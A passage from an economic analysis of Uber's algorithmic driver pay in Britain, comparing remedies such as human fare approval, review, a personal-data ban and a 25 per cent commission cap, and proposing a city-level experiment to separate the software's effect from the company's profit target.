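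### Three remedies and the reported results

| Reported result | Approval of each fare | Review on request | No personal data in pricing | Uber limited to 25 per cent of total fares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower pay for time spent driving | Little change | Corrects individual mistakes | Little change on average | Probably higher pay, at least at first |
| More waiting | No change | No change | No change | Could get worse |
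| More money for Uber per hour of driving | Little change | No change | Lower only if Uber profits from personal offers | Lower, unless fares rise |
| Bigger gaps between drivers | Little change | No change unless they break a rule | Smaller, if personal data caused them | Uncertain |

Nobody approved fares under Uber's old commission or under the formula that replaced it, so the lack of an approver cannot explain why pay fell when the formula changed. An approver who saw a £40 fare with £24 for the driver would have had no reason to object unless Uber had said that drivers should get £30, and in that case the software could have paid £30 without an approver.

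Supporters of human decisions could reply that people did lose some control, because they can foresee the results of a rate per mile but not those of a model's target. That is a good reason to have people set rates they can understand, but not to have them approve each fare. According to Digital Watch's *Legal action targets Uber AI pay model*, the claimant originally demanded a return to "transparent, human-monitored pay setting". The transparency would probably help drivers more than the monitoring.

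**Review.** A driver in the Oxford study challenged a price after learning what the passenger had paid. According to the driver, Uber replied that anyone who takes the upfront price has accepted it. An independent reviewer would have had no rule under which to raise the pay. Review also could not have shortened drivers' waiting time, and most drivers could not have complained about Uber's share because they did not know it. Drivers gained much more from the right to obtain their data, because that data provided the only detailed evidence of what had happened.

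If Uber is telling the truth when it says it doesn't use personal data to set prices, a ban on doing so would have changed none of the results. If it does use personal data, a ban might have narrowed the gap between the 21 drivers who gained and the 93 who lost, but Uber could still have paid all of them less.

A limit on Uber's share is the only one of these remedies aimed at the money, and its effect depends heavily on its wording. Uber's share of each fare already averaged 25 per cent, so capping that average at 25 per cent would have changed nothing. In the example with fares of £10 and £40, capping Uber's share of the combined fares at 25 per cent would cut its take from £17 to £12.50 and give the drivers another £4.50. Capping its share of each fare would give them £6 more instead of £4.50, but Uber might then stop paying extra for trips that few drivers want.

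Even a well-written cap would not have restored all the lost pay. Uber kept £3.23 more per hour of driving than before. If drivers had received all of that, and spent 53 per cent of their logged-in time driving, they would have gained about £1.70 per logged-in hour, a little over half of the £3.14 they lost. The periods don't match exactly, so this is a rough estimate.

The gain might not last, either. In *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate*, Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023) studied what happened when Uber raised fares. Drivers earned more per trip, but they worked longer hours, so each had fewer trips per hour. Within about two months, hourly earnings had returned to roughly their old level. Two of the three economists worked for Uber, which has an interest in this result, but the result is plausible where anyone can log in at any time. A limit on Uber's share would probably protect hourly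 pay only if combined with pay for waiting time or some control on the number of drivers. New York's minimum deals with part of this problem.

### How to separate the software from the company

Dynamic pricing reached London months before some other parts of Britain, so researchers could use some existing data to compare the change in London with places that still had the old system. They would also need the exact dates, which Uber has not published, and the number of drivers logged in during each hour, to see how much of the waiting came from recruitment.

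A test for personal pricing would need every offer, including those that drivers refused, because completed trips alone are misleading. Suppose Uber offers two drivers the same ten prices, and one accepts all of them while the other accepts only the five highest. The second driver's completed trips will pay more on average, although Uber treated both drivers alike.

An experiment could separate human involvement from the company's objective. Uber, or a regulator with the power to require it, would randomly assign cities to four groups:

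| | Uber's usual profit target | Uber limited to 25 per cent of total fares |
|---|---|---|
| **Software sets pay alone** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| **Staff can change the software's prices** | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Staff in groups 3 and 4 could approve prices for each district every 15 minutes, which is more realistic than approving each trip. Comparing groups 1 and 3 would show what a person adds under the usual target, and comparing groups 1 and 2 would show what the target does when no person is involved. Group 4 would show whether staff become more useful when the company asks for less profit. A fifth group, with the old rates per mile and minute, would show the effect of dynamic pricing.

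The experiment should assign whole cities because drivers in the same city compete for trips, and a higher price for some affects how long others wait. It should last at least six months because earnings may take two months to settle after a change. The main outcome should be pay per logged-in hour after expenses, since pay per trip would leave out the time drivers spend waiting.

Market power needs a separate comparison, because even a company with a modest target can pay badly if its drivers have no other work available. Researchers could run the same groups in cities with and without a strong rival to Uber. They could also measure how much drivers cut their hours when pay falls. If a 10 per cent pay cut reduces drivers' hours by only 2 per cent, Uber can hold pay down with a printed price list almost as easily as with a model. If drivers leave quickly for a rival, dynamic pay should do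 much less damage, whether or not anyone approves the prices.
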